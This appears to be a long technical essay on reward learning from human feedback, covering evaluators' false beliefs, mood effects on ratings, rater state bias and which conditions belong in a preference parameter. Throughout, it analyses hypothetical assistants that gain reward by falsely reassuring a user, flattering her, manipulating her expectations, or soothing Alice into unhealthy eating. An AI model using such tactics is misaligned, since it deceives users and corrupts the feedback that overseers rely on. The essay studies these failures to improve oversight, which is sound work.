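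They prove that when training on partial observations goes wrong, the average overestimate of reward is larger or the average underestimate is smaller than under the best policy, provided that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. Average believed reward equals average true reward, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher believed reward and a lower true reward than the policy that is best. Believed reward minus true reward is then larger for the policy that looks best, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller.

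### Correcting for the belief

If the developer knows what Mira believed, he can interpret her feedback accordingly. He learns from A's honest reports that success is worth 10 and failure 0. Her score of 9 for B's report then fits a 90 per cent belief in success, and he can work out from B's actual results that B earns 5.

This can fail without the honest reports. If Mira only ever compares B's report with doing nothing, which scores 0, the developer learns that 0.9x + 0.1y = 9, where x is the value of success and y the value of failure. The intended answer, x = 10 and y = 0, fits this equation, but so does x = 0 and y = 90, which would give the assistant a reason to fail on purpose. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of differences between return functions that an evaluator's choices can never reveal. In general, her choices determine the return function only up to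 a constant and this ambiguity, even if the developer has unlimited data and knows her beliefs exactly.

When the return is not ambiguous, small errors in the assumed beliefs change the inferred return only slightly. Lang and colleagues also tested the correction on four simple software-installation problems with a simulated evaluator. The standard method missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck because the data left the return ambiguous.

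People do not hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events, so the beliefs in this method are hard to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief by how strongly the person thinks certain features are present. One of its examples is an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand. The hand was sometimes only in front of a ball, but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. A developer who knows this can credit the approval to grasping, which is what the evaluators believed they saw.

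The developer's features need not match the person's. Lang and Forré show that it is enough, for instance, if his features can be translated linearly into hers in a way that agrees with her beliefs about each observation. They suggest that large AI models could supply such features but have not tested this.

### Beliefs about what comes next

An evaluator who sees everything that happened can still be wrong about what will follow. Developers often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people judge a clip partly by how they expect it to continue. A chess player who only wants White to win may prefer a clip in which White captures the queen because she expects the capture to lead to a win.

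Their main example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid, with a penalty of 1 for every step. In one clip it takes a single step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the second clip, even though its penalty is larger. Someone who thinks the robot will leave on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, prefers the first. If she is wrong and the developer assumes her beliefs about the grid are correct, he will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake.

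Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by

r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where r is the person's reward and V(s_T) is what she expects to gain after the clip ends. If she expects 9 after the first clip and 7 after the second, the totals are 8 and 5. If she believes that the left edge leads nowhere, they are −1 and 5. A developer who fits r and V together can attribute the difference to V. Clips of different lengths help him tell them apart, since r counts at every step and V only at the last.

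They prove that when a pair of functions r and V reproduces a person's choices between clips, r also gives her preferences over complete futures, even if her expectations are false. The proof assumes that she imagines every clip continuing according to the same rules, and that no clip permanently changes how often each state occurs. The second assumption fails for someone who thinks that a single mistake could ruin everything that follows.

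### Evaluating under correct beliefs

Carroll and colleagues suggest an objective that scores each transition as the person would score it if her beliefs were correct. Mira's refund then scores 6 under policy A and 5 under policy B, so the assistant gains nothing from reassuring her falsely. The objective might also settle the conflict between the two Bobs. If Bob likes conspiracy theories only because he believes them, the conspiracy theorist may agree with natural Bob that exposure is bad once his beliefs are corrected. But if exposure has drawn his attention to the thrill of secret knowledge, he may still give exposure +100.

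In practice, the developer or the assistant will usually have to decide which beliefs are correct. An assistant that wrongly thinks the soup is fresh will serve it over Mira's objections and record that she would have wanted it. The suggestion also requires knowing how she would judge if her beliefs were different. Nobody can infer both her beliefs and her wants from her choices without further assumptions, or turn her into an idealised observer who knows everything.

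Even with those problems solved, giving Mira correct beliefs could change what she is judging. Suppose a surprise party is worth 8 to her if she doesn't expect it and 3 if she does. An assistant that scores the party as if she knew about it in advance has no reason to keep the secret. The modeller should instead ask how Mira, knowing all the facts, would judge a party at which she is surprised. In this cross-state evaluation, the judging Mira has correct beliefs, and her ignorance at the party is one of the facts she judges, so it belongs in the evaluated state.

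### Dread, hope and unwelcome news

The party is worth more because of what Mira doesn't know, and other beliefs can also make her life better or worse while she holds them. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility to the feelings people have before they learn how things will turn out, and shows that these feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time.

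An investor chooses on Monday between a safe payment of 5 on Friday and a gamble worth 6 on average. A week of worrying about the gamble would reduce its value to her from 6 to 4, so she plans to take the safe payment. By Friday there is no week of worry left to avoid, so she prefers the gamble and will switch if she still can, even though her utility function hasn't changed. If she foresees this on Monday, she will worry all week despite her plan.

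Feelings of this kind can also make information harmful. In the standard theory, a person acting alone is never worse off for learning something for free, since she can ignore it. But suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of having an untreatable disease, and let q be the probability she gives to having it. If dread lowers her utility by 10q², she loses 0.4 without a test and an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 with one, so she is better off not knowing. If dread lowers it by 10√q, she loses about 4.5 without the test and still an average of 2 with it, so she should take it. If dread lowers it by 10q, she is indifferent.

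Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, find several shortcomings in this explanation when people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Someone who avoids a test may also be protecting a belief that she has already distorted. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (2025) gives conditions under which an analyst can tell these explanations apart, using choices among sets of options that become available later, depending on how an uncertain event turns out.

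Whichever formula is right, dread of a disease belongs in the evaluated state, where the reward function can score both the illness and the fear. Dread is not an error about the disease, but a modeller who removes every effect of belief from the feedback would remove it along with the errors.

### The experience machine

If pleasant beliefs have value, an assistant can produce that value by changing a person's beliefs and nothing else. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would float in a tank, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to connect, because we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it.

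He argues against the view that only experiences matter. If a person's reward function took only her experiences and beliefs as input, it would give the machine the highest possible score, and her refusal would be a mistake. The natural reading of her refusal is that her reward function also depends on whether the novel and the friend exist.

Critics reply that people may refuse to enter the experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have. To check this, suppose that someone who would refuse learns she has been in the machine all along and may now leave for a very different life. If she would rather stay, her refusal was partly a preference for the familiar. But her life in the machine can include other people she has come to care about, so staying doesn't show that only her experiences matter to her. Someone who would never enter the machine may still give experiences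 a good deal of weight, since she can prefer a happy life outside it to a miserable one.

### The pointers problem

The experience machine is a reason to score facts as well as beliefs, but which facts a person's values are about is not always clear. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth notes that people care about things they infer and never observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy, not merely to believe that the stranger is happy. But "happy" and "stranger" are variables in their model of the world, and that model may be wrong.

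He gives an example in which an AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but she doesn't notice an unreported genocide in another. The system may infer that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It would then have learned to optimise her estimate of how good a world is instead of how good it actually is, as also happened with Mira's refund.

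A person can have preferences about things that don't exist. If Mira puts out a bowl of soup every year for her grandmother's ghost, she wants the ghost to be content, but no fact about the world corresponds to the ghost's contentment. An assistant that uses her model of the world will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may contain nothing for her preference to refer to. Asking what Mira would want if her beliefs were correct doesn't solve the problem, because she might drop the custom or keep it up in memory of her grandmother.

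Abram Demski, in a reply to Wentworth, argues that an assistant should adopt a person's prior, her starting assumptions about what is likely, along with her utility function. If she had good reason to trust the assistant's model, an assistant that started from her prior would come to trust it too, so she loses nothing. If she had no such reason, she has grounds to reject plans based on that model. Since people's actual beliefs are often badly mistaken, he means the prior they would endorse on reflection. He hopes this would also cover things people value that don't exist, such as ghosts, because people often find out that something they valued isn't real and have views on how to deal with it.

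This account of correct beliefs is better than substituting the assistant's beliefs for Mira's, because her own standards of evidence determine when she should defer. Those standards are still difficult to find out, and two people with different standards could hold different beliefs about the same bowl of soup and each be right by their own standards.

### Scoring facts and beliefs together

The refund example shows what each choice of inputs leads to. In the next table, Mira gains up to 5 points from peace of mind, in proportion to her confidence that she will get the money. She loses up to 4 points from being misled, in proportion to the gap between her confidence and the truth. That gap is always zero under policy A and averages 0.5 under policy B.

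| What the reward function takes as input | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Only her belief about the refund | 6 | 9 |
| Only the refund | 6 | 5 |
| The refund and her peace of mind | 9 | 9.5 |
| The refund, her peace of mind and whether she is misled | 9 | 7.5 |

For derived preferences, the second row is enough. Mira wanted the refund, and she used her belief only to judge whether she had got it. The arguments about the experience machine and the hidden massacre also count against the first row, while dread and hope are reasons to include her beliefs as well as the facts. But a function that adds peace of mind to the facts can still favour deceiving her, as the third row shows. To capture the objection to being deceived, the function must consider her belief and the facts together, because the same confident belief is harmless if the refund is coming but a deception if the assistant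 knows it isn't.

The modeller can put the refund in the world state and Mira's confidence in the evaluated state. The weights of 5 and 4 belong in the preference parameter, because they express how much she cares about comfort and honesty, which varies between people. Some patients, for example, want every detail of a prognosis, while others ask their doctors to spare them. An assistant can't learn the weight on honesty from Mira's feedback on policy B, because she doesn't know that it misled her. It would have to ask her beforehand how much she minds being misled.

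## Moods and emotions

Mira's worry is about her refund, and it ends when the money arrives. A low mood usually isn't about anything in particular. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, draw this contrast between anger and a bad mood, and observe that people in a bad mood are seldom thinking about its cause. They may then mistake the mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging, such as a bowl of soup.

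Hunger was fairly easy to place because it mainly changes what food is worth to a person. Mood is harder because it can shift all of her ratings, change how much particular goods matter to her, or be something she values for its own sake.

### Three effects of mood

Let m be Mira's mood while she judges, with 1 for good and 0 for low. If R(x) is what an event x is worth to her apart from mood, a uniform shift gives

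rating(x) = R(x) + b·m.

This is the effect in Mira's table, where b is 1.

If mood changes the weight of particular goods, her evaluation is

R_m(x) = w_1(m)v_1(x) + … + w_k(m)v_k(x),

where v_j(x) is how much of the j-th good the event provides. Suppose soup gives her 4 points of nourishment and 2 of comfort, while a salad gives 7 of nourishment and no comfort. In a good mood she weights both goods equally and prefers the salad by 7 to 6. If a low mood doubles the weight of comfort, she prefers the soup by 8 to 7.

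If she values the mood itself, her reward function is

R(x, m′) = R(x) + c·m′,

where m′ is the mood she is in as a result of the event. An evening with music that cheers her up is then worth c points more than the same evening without it.

A uniform shift belongs in feedback error because it doesn't change what Mira wants from the soup. A mood she values belongs in the evaluated state. A change of weights could go in either the evaluated state or the preference parameter. As with hunger, that choice determines whether tomorrow's dinner should depend on Mira's present mood or her future one.

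The shift and the valued mood are easy to confuse. If Mira rates the evening while the music is still cheering her up, m and m′ are the same mood, and her rating rises by b + c. Such ratings cannot show how much of the rise is a benefit to her.

### What cancels in a comparison

Mira's good mood adds a point to both soup and nothing, so it cancels when she chooses between them. If she is hungry, soup leads by 6 points in either mood. The shift doesn't cancel if the developer asks her to rate recipes. Suppose she tries a recipe worth 6 to her in a low mood and one worth 5.5 in a good mood. She rates them 6 and 6.5, and the developer keeps the worse recipe. More ratings would fix this if her mood had nothing to do with which recipe she got, because each recipe would receive the bonus equally often.

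Comparisons remove the shift only when Mira judges both options in the same mood. Even then, they don't remove a change in her weights, since her choice between soup and salad reverses.

### Weather and life satisfaction

The best-known evidence that mood shifts ratings comes from two experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one of them, 61 students sat in a small soundproofed room, described a happy or a sad event from their lives, and then rated how satisfied they were with life in general. The experimenters told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Recalling a sad event lowered satisfaction less when students could blame the room for how they felt, and more when they thought the room should have cheered them up. What they had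 been told made no such difference to students who recalled a happy event.

In the other experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their feelings as information about their lives, and stop doing so when they notice that the feelings have an irrelevant cause.

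Larger datasets do not support a weather effect of that size. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calculates that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. He cites a survey of a million Americans that found no effect, even on days with unusual weather for the season. He describes the effect in 90,000 Australian survey responses as basically zero, although the economists who analysed them considered it robust and about as large as the effect of acquiring a mild disability. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier*, reports a large Chinese study that found slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days.

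One defence of the original result is that Schwarz and Clore picked days likely to affect mood, such as the first sunny days of spring. Simonsohn replies that the difference came from the rainy days, which were several days into a rainy spell. He adds that the failure of the weather result doesn't refute the theory. The large surveys didn't measure mood, so they mainly show that weather is a poor way to change it, and are little evidence of how ratings change when mood does.

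Other evidence suggests the shift is not always uniform. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which participants spent time in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The pleasant room raised their ratings of life as a whole but lowered their satisfaction with their own housing, presumably because their housing looked worse by comparison. The wording of a question can also reverse the effect. Schwarz and Clore discuss an experiment in which happy readers concluded that a sad story had failed to make them sad. Their good mood led them to judge the story better as entertainment but worse as a sad story. A developer who subtracts the same mood bonus from every rating would therefore misjudge both the housing and the story.

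### Raters in different states

Most developers of AI assistants collect comparisons, which are safe from a uniform shift but not from a change of weights. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens when the people who compare responses do so in different states, for example calm or under strain. If r(x, y | s) is the score that a rater in state s gives to response y to request x, the share of labels that favour y over y′ is the average

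p̄ = E_s[σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))].

The developer then fits a single difference in reward to this pooled share.

Suppose raters favour y by 1 point in one state, which accounts for 70 per cent of the labels, and favour y′ by 1 point in the other. They choose y with probability 0.731 in the first state and 0.269 in the second, so

p̄ = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 ≈ 0.592.

The difference that fits this share is ln(0.592/0.408), or about 0.37. The result is a slight preference that the raters don't have in either state, as when the developer ignored Mira's hunger. The same arithmetic applies when the hidden difference is between raters rather than between one rater's moods.

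Training can enlarge such a bias. Developers typically train a model to earn more reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. If λ is the strength of the penalty and the raters' state changes the difference in fitted reward between y and y′ by Δr, the odds of producing y rather than y′ are multiplied by e^(Δr/λ) at the theoretical optimum. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 20 per cent of labels come from raters in a state that raises their chance of choosing y by 15 percentage points. This raises the share of all labels favouring y from 50 to 53 per cent, and Δr is about 0.12. If λ is 0.1, an illustrative value chosen here, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

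Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the bias if they worked under the same conditions. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1. By the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, the average of their labels is only as precise as the average of about 48 independent ones. The bias would be the same size even if all the raters were independent. The developer may not notice it, since a reward model tested on labels from the same raters will appear accurate.

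All of these numbers are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but they have not measured any effect of raters' states on preference data or on a trained model. They suspect that raters under sustained strain prefer responses that validate a person's feelings immediately and unconditionally. But most of the evidence that annotators work under strain comes from content moderation, where they see violent and abusive material, rather than from comparing responses. The proposed pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of a public model on 200 prompts. This could show whether the measures work, but not whether raters' states caused any difference. They also suggest a controlled experiment comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would be a more direct test.

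### Mood as a summary of recent surprises

A modeller who includes mood also needs to know how it changes. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble, and asked them after every two or three choices how happy they were. Their happiness did not rise as their earnings grew. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that was not statistically significant.

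The following model explained on average 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings:

Happiness_t = w_0 + the sum over trials j ≤ t of γ^(t−j)(w_1·CR_j + w_2·EV_j + w_3·RPE_j).

CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. If she chose the gamble, EV is its expected value and RPE is the reward prediction error, what she received minus what she expected. All three weights were positive on average, and w_3 was larger than w_2. Suppose she takes a gamble with an expected value of £1 and receives nothing. The expectation adds w_2 to her happiness and the disappointment subtracts w_3, so she ends up less happy than if she had never had the chance to win.

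The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so a pound received five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of one received just now. Mood in this model is a stock like satiation, except that it records expectations and surprises instead of meals.

Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results. But the surprises that matter may vary with the task. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task in which the size of rewards was unrelated to their probability. Happiness followed errors in predicting the probability, which helped people learn the task, but not surprises that were irrelevant to learning.

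Mood can in turn change how good a reward seems. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, had 56 people learn which slot machines paid out most often. Each person then won or lost $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw and learned about a new set of machines. Finally, they chose between old and new machines that paid out equally often. Among people whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods, winners preferred the new machines and losers preferred the old ones. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The draw didn't affect anyone's estimates of how often the machines paid, which suggests it changed how much a win seemed to be worth. The result was only borderline significant in each of the two groups tested, of 30 and 26 people.

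In Eldar and Niv's model, mood m lies between −1 and 1 and a reward r feels like r·f^m. If f is 1, mood has no effect, and if f is above 1, rewards feel larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. With v as the reward a person expects, the prediction error is

δ = r·f^m − v,

and after each outcome she updates

v ← v + η_v·δ,

h ← h + η_h(δ − h),

m = tanh(h).

Here h is a running average of recent prediction errors, η_v and η_h are learning rates, and tanh keeps mood bounded.

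Suppose a machine always pays 10, and a person starts with a neutral mood and expects nothing. Let f be 1.2 and both learning speeds be 0.1. The first payment is a surprise of 10, which raises her mood to 0.76, so the next payment feels like 11.5. She comes to expect more than 10. When her mood returns to normal, the payments disappoint her, and her mood turns bad, which makes 10 feel like less. In Eldar and Niv's simulation with these values, mood and expectations kept oscillating although the payments never changed. When f was 1, expectations settled at 10.

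Mood multiplies rewards in this model, so it widens or narrows the gap between two options, but it cannot reverse their order.

It is tempting to treat this bias as an error, since winning on a wheel of fortune says nothing about the next slot machine. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that the same bias is often useful. When spring comes, fruit becomes more abundant on all trees at once. An animal that finds more than it expected on several trees should raise its expectations of the others, and a good mood does this by adding a bonus to each reward:

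v ← v + η(f·m + r − v).

In this version, m is the running average of prediction errors itself. If the animal expects 10 from a tree and finds 12, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its expectation to 10.2. With a mood bonus of 2, the expectation rises to 10.4, which is closer to the truth if all the trees are improving.

Whether a mood is evidence therefore depends on its cause. If a new cook has improved the whole menu, Mira's good mood after three fine dishes is a reason to expect more from the fourth, but a good mood from winning a raffle is not. The modeller needs to know the cause, just as Schwarz and Clore's participants needed to know it before they could discount their mood.

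### Emotions as priorities between goals

Eldar and Niv's model places mood on a single scale from bad to good, but emotions differ in other ways too. Schwarz and Clore note that two unpleasant emotions can affect judgement differently, because each also carries information about its cause. These differences are hard to predict. One theory predicts them from how certain and how much in control an emotion makes people feel, but when *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025) extended a test of it to hope, the results did not support the theory's assumptions.

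Liu and colleagues treat an emotion as a set of priorities. In their simulation, mentioned earlier, a network rewarded for long survival maps the current state s_t to weights w_t = e(s_t) on energy, safety and achievement, which add up to 1. The agent then chooses the action with the highest weighted value

w_t · Q(s_t, a, w_t),

where Q lists how much each action is expected to contribute to each goal. Suppose recharging contributes 4 to energy and nothing to achievement, while picking fruit contributes 6 to achievement and nothing to energy. With weights of 0.7 on energy and 0.3 on achievement, recharging wins by 2.8 to 1.8. If the weights are reversed, picking fruit wins by 4.2 to 1.2.

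The agent's network learned to favour energy early on, though nobody had programmed the agent to put energy first when its battery was low. The network could shift to achievement once there was no way to recharge, and its priorities tended to persist instead of changing at every step. It also did better than the hand-written priority rules that Liu and colleagues tried.

Since these priorities serve a fixed goal, a modeller can put the emotion in the evaluated state and leave the goal unchanged. The simulation doesn't show that human emotions work this way, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have a complete model of them. They also chose the network's goal, survival, so they could reward the network for it. A modeller who sees Mira put safety first when she is frightened has no independent record of the goal her fear is meant to serve, so the modeller cannot easily tell whether the fear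 serves it well. This is even harder to tell with depression.

### An assistant paid by ratings

Suppose developers reward an assistant according to Mira's numerical ratings, and a good mood raises her ratings by one point. The assistant can improve her soup from a 6 to a 6.5, or leave the soup at 6 and flatter her into a good mood, which gets a 7. Flattery would add the same point if the soup were terrible, so the assistant gains from lifting her mood whatever else it does. Asking her to compare two replies removes the effect of the mood she was already in, but if one of the replies flatters her, she may take her improved mood as a sign of that reply's quality.

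The model of Rutledge and colleagues suggests other ways to exploit ratings. Because surprises fade quickly, an assistant gains most by saving a pleasant one until just before Mira rates it. It can also gain by lowering her expectations. If a refund worth 10 arrives when she expected EV, the two terms for expectation and surprise add up to

w_2·EV + w_3(10 − EV) = 10w_3 − (w_3 − w_2)EV.

Since w_3 is larger than w_2, a lower expectation gives a higher rating. With invented weights of 0.5 for w_2 and 0.8 for w_3, the total is 5.3 if the assistant tells Mira she has a 90 per cent chance of a refund and 7.4 if it tells her 20 per cent. The assistant gained by making her too confident when she rated it before the money was due, but if she rates it afterwards, and if results from small bets carry over to refunds, it gains by making her too pessimistic.

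A developer can try to remove these incentives by treating mood as error and subtracting its estimated effect from each rating. The next table shows what the assistant then gains by putting Mira in a good mood, assuming the true effect of mood on her rating is 1 point and she does not value the mood itself.

| Developer's estimate of the effect | Assistant's gain from lifting her mood |
|---|---|
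| 0 (no correction) | +1.0 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | −0.3 |

If the estimate is too low, some of the incentive remains, and if it is too high, the assistant does better by keeping her in a low mood, which is worse than the original problem. The developer also has to measure her mood correctly, because the assistant can still gain from any improvement that the measurement misses.

Mood's effect on a rating is hard to estimate. In *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, people's current feelings and their satisfaction rose and fell together, but the study could not rule out a common cause. Better soup could raise both Mira's mood and her rating, and a developer who attributed the whole connection to mood would remove part of the soup's own effect from the rating. The correction may also have to differ from person to person, since Willroth, John and colleagues propose in *Understanding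 short-term variability in life satisfaction* that people evaluate their lives by different processes.

If Mira values being cheerful, a correction that removes the entire effect of mood from her ratings goes too far, because it leaves the assistant no reason to play the music she enjoys. To separate the bias b from the value c, the developer can ask her to choose between two future evenings that differ only in whether there is music to cheer her up. She makes the choice in a single mood, so b cancels and her preference reflects c. The developer can ask the same question about an evening on which the assistant flatters her, provided the developer describes it to her as flattery.

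## Criteria for what belongs in the preference parameter

Even after a developer corrects Mira's ratings for her mood, she may still give more weight to comfort when her mood is low. The developer then has to decide whether that is a change in what she prefers.

Economists meet the same difficulty when a policy changes people's tastes along with their incomes, because people may be better off by their old tastes but not by their new ones, or the reverse. *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) addresses this problem. But before economists can compare old tastes with new ones, they have to decide which changes are changes of taste.

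Several criteria could decide what belongs in the preference parameter θ. Whose reward function an assistant should serve is a separate question, so both of Bob's conditions can belong in θ even if the assistant should ignore what the conspiracy theorist wants.

### How long a condition lasts

The simplest proposal is to put lasting conditions in θ and passing ones in the evaluated state. This gives the right result for Mira's vegetarianism and for her hunger, and a developer can apply it knowing only how long each condition lasts. It also has some intuitive support because a preference someone has held for most of her life seems more her own than one she had for an afternoon. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds it plausible that fulfilling a person's strongest desire counts for more if she had it for fifty years than if she had it for five minutes. He thinks it is unclear whether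 the same is true of weak desires.

How long a condition lasts does not determine whether it is a value. Someone very poor may be hungry for most of a decade, but she still wants food because she is hungry. Values can also be brief. Parfit imagines talking to a stranger on a train about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will fade. Brief conditions can also have lasting consequences. If only lasting conditions belonged in the preference parameter, an assistant could make Mira infatuated for a week and arrange her wedding in that time without having influenced her reward function.

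Weighting desires in proportion to how long they last leads to odd advice. In another of Parfit's examples, a man's two strongest desires for fifty years are that Venice be saved and that he help to save it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. Suppose all three desires have a strength of 10 when he holds them, and the new one will last for the five years he has left. Multiplying strength by years gives the old desires a combined 1,000 and the new one 50, so he should keep paying into the Venice fund, although he no longer cares about the city and never will again.

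How long someone has had a desire seems to matter only as evidence. A desire that has survived many moods and changes of circumstance probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But if an assistant has exposed Bob to conspiracy theories every day for ten years, his ten years as a conspiracy theorist don't show whether he would remain one if the exposure stopped.

### Whether the preference rests on others

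A modeller might reserve θ for fundamental preferences, because derived ones change whenever the relevant beliefs do. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call a preference fundamental if no other preferences, together with beliefs, ground or justify it. On this view, θ stays the same when Mira finds today's date on the soup and decides to eat it.

This criterion is useful only if people have fundamental preferences and these sometimes change. The philosopher Richard Bradley has doubted whether any preferences are fundamental, since even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that if every preference rested on others, the chain of preferences would be either endless, which a brain cannot store, or circular, which would justify nothing. They add that people who explain what they want usually reach a point where they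 just like one thing more. A woman may prefer the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5 because of a book she loved as a child, but that memory explains her preference without justifying it.

Stigler and Becker denied that fundamental preferences change. On their account, people who stopped wearing shoulder pads after the 1980s had wanted social distinction all along, and only the means of achieving it changed. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant can be as arbitrary as the assumption that tastes changed. They add that if preferences are states of the brain, then heroin, brain damage, pregnancy or growing up could alter them directly. They argue that information can also change preferences, and give the example of a sociable person who loses her taste for company after a letter informs her that someone she loved has died, although she has learned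 nothing that makes parties a worse way to get something else she wants.

Strohmaier and Messerli make a good case that fundamental preferences change, but it is less clear that a modeller should put all such preferences, and only those, in θ. An addict may want heroin for its own sake, in which case his craving counts as fundamental, just as a love of music does. The criterion can also classify people's preferences differently when they behave identically. Strohmaier and Messerli compare a believer who wants to do good and thinks God commands it with one who wants to obey God and thinks God commands doing good. If both lose their faith, the first loses only a belief about how to do good, while the second loses the object of a fundamental preference.

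The result also depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. Mira's preference for "soup" changes with her hunger, but her preference for "soup when hungry" does not. Strohmaier and Messerli, following Dietrich and List, object to always including internal states in the descriptions of outcomes, because this attributes to people preferences over an implausibly large number of finely described outcomes. A modeller could reply by including an internal state only where it is a simple addition and people plausibly have the resulting preferences. Hunger is a simple addition to the description of a meal, and people clearly have views about eating when hungry and when full. It would be far less natural to attribute to an atheist a settled ranking of the ways she might pray if she believed. But how well a state meets this test is a matter of degree, and low mood falls somewhere between hunger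 and religious belief.

### Desires that depend on their own persistence

Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it by then. Parfit calls such a desire implicitly conditional on its own persistence. This suggests that the modeller can ask people whether they want something to happen even if they have stopped wanting it by then. The condition behind the desire belongs in the evaluated state if they say no, and in θ if they say yes.

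This criterion fits the formal difference between the state and the preference parameter. If Mira is hungry and orders soup that will arrive when she is full, the soup scores −2 with hunger in the evaluated state and +6 with hunger in the preference parameter. The −2 doesn't override anything she wants if she wants the soup only on condition that she is still hungry, but scoring an event by her later condition does override an unconditional desire.

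Parfit says many ordinary desires are conditional on their own persistence. We often want things because getting them would satisfy us or missing them would distress us, and neither will happen once the desire has gone. His desire for the stranger's success is not conditional in this way, and neither are desires about what happens after death. A person who thinks death is the end cannot want Venice to survive her only on condition that she still wants it then. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career.

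The same question can distinguish two vegetarians who both score chicken soup at −10. One objects to killing animals and doesn't want to be served chicken even if she stops caring about that. The other finds meat disgusting and would happily eat it if the disgust wore off.

A difficulty is that the least flexible people give the firmest answers. Bob, the conspiracy theorist, wants exposure even if he returns to his natural condition, and infatuated couples promise to stay together even if their love fades. If an unconditional desire automatically counted at later times, fanatics would have more say over their futures than other people have over theirs.

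Putting a condition in θ does not give it that weight, however, and Parfit's discussion shows why placement and weight should stay separate. He thinks a person can usually ignore a desire she lost by changing her mind about what is worth wanting. His own desire to be a poet ended without such a change, since he still thought poetry as worthwhile as ever. Even so, he says, most of us would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. So an unconditional desire may lose its force once it is past. But Natural Bob still has his desire when the assistant decides whether to expose him. A person's freedom to disregard her past desires therefore doesn't give an assistant permission to make her lose her present ones.

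### What the person would endorse

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A natural way to decide between the two requests is to choose the one she would stand by after thinking it over. On this view, θ contains only the evaluations a person endorses on reflection, and any others count as feedback error.

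Alice's story also shows how the criterion can go wrong. In the story's second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She then sincerely endorses both the food and the soothing, though she would have been horrified when she made the first request. If an assistant can shape how she reflects, her endorsement is weak evidence that it treated her well.

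Philosophers have tried to avoid this by idealising the person who reflects. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth described an observer who knows every non-moral fact, imagines everything vividly, is impartial and consistent, and has no passions directed at particular people. He meant this as an account of moral judgement, and it is a poor guide to what one person wants, because an observer with no personal attachments would not share Mira's wish to honour her grandmother.

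Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a person's desire rational if it would survive that person's repeated, vivid confrontation with the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Harsanyi had made a similar proposal in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguishing the preferences people reveal from those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Both proposals handle Mira's false suspicion of the soup well. But vivid confrontation may also destroy desires that involve no mistake. Someone who repeatedly pictures what happens to soup after she swallows it may lose her appetite without learning that she was wrong to enjoy it.

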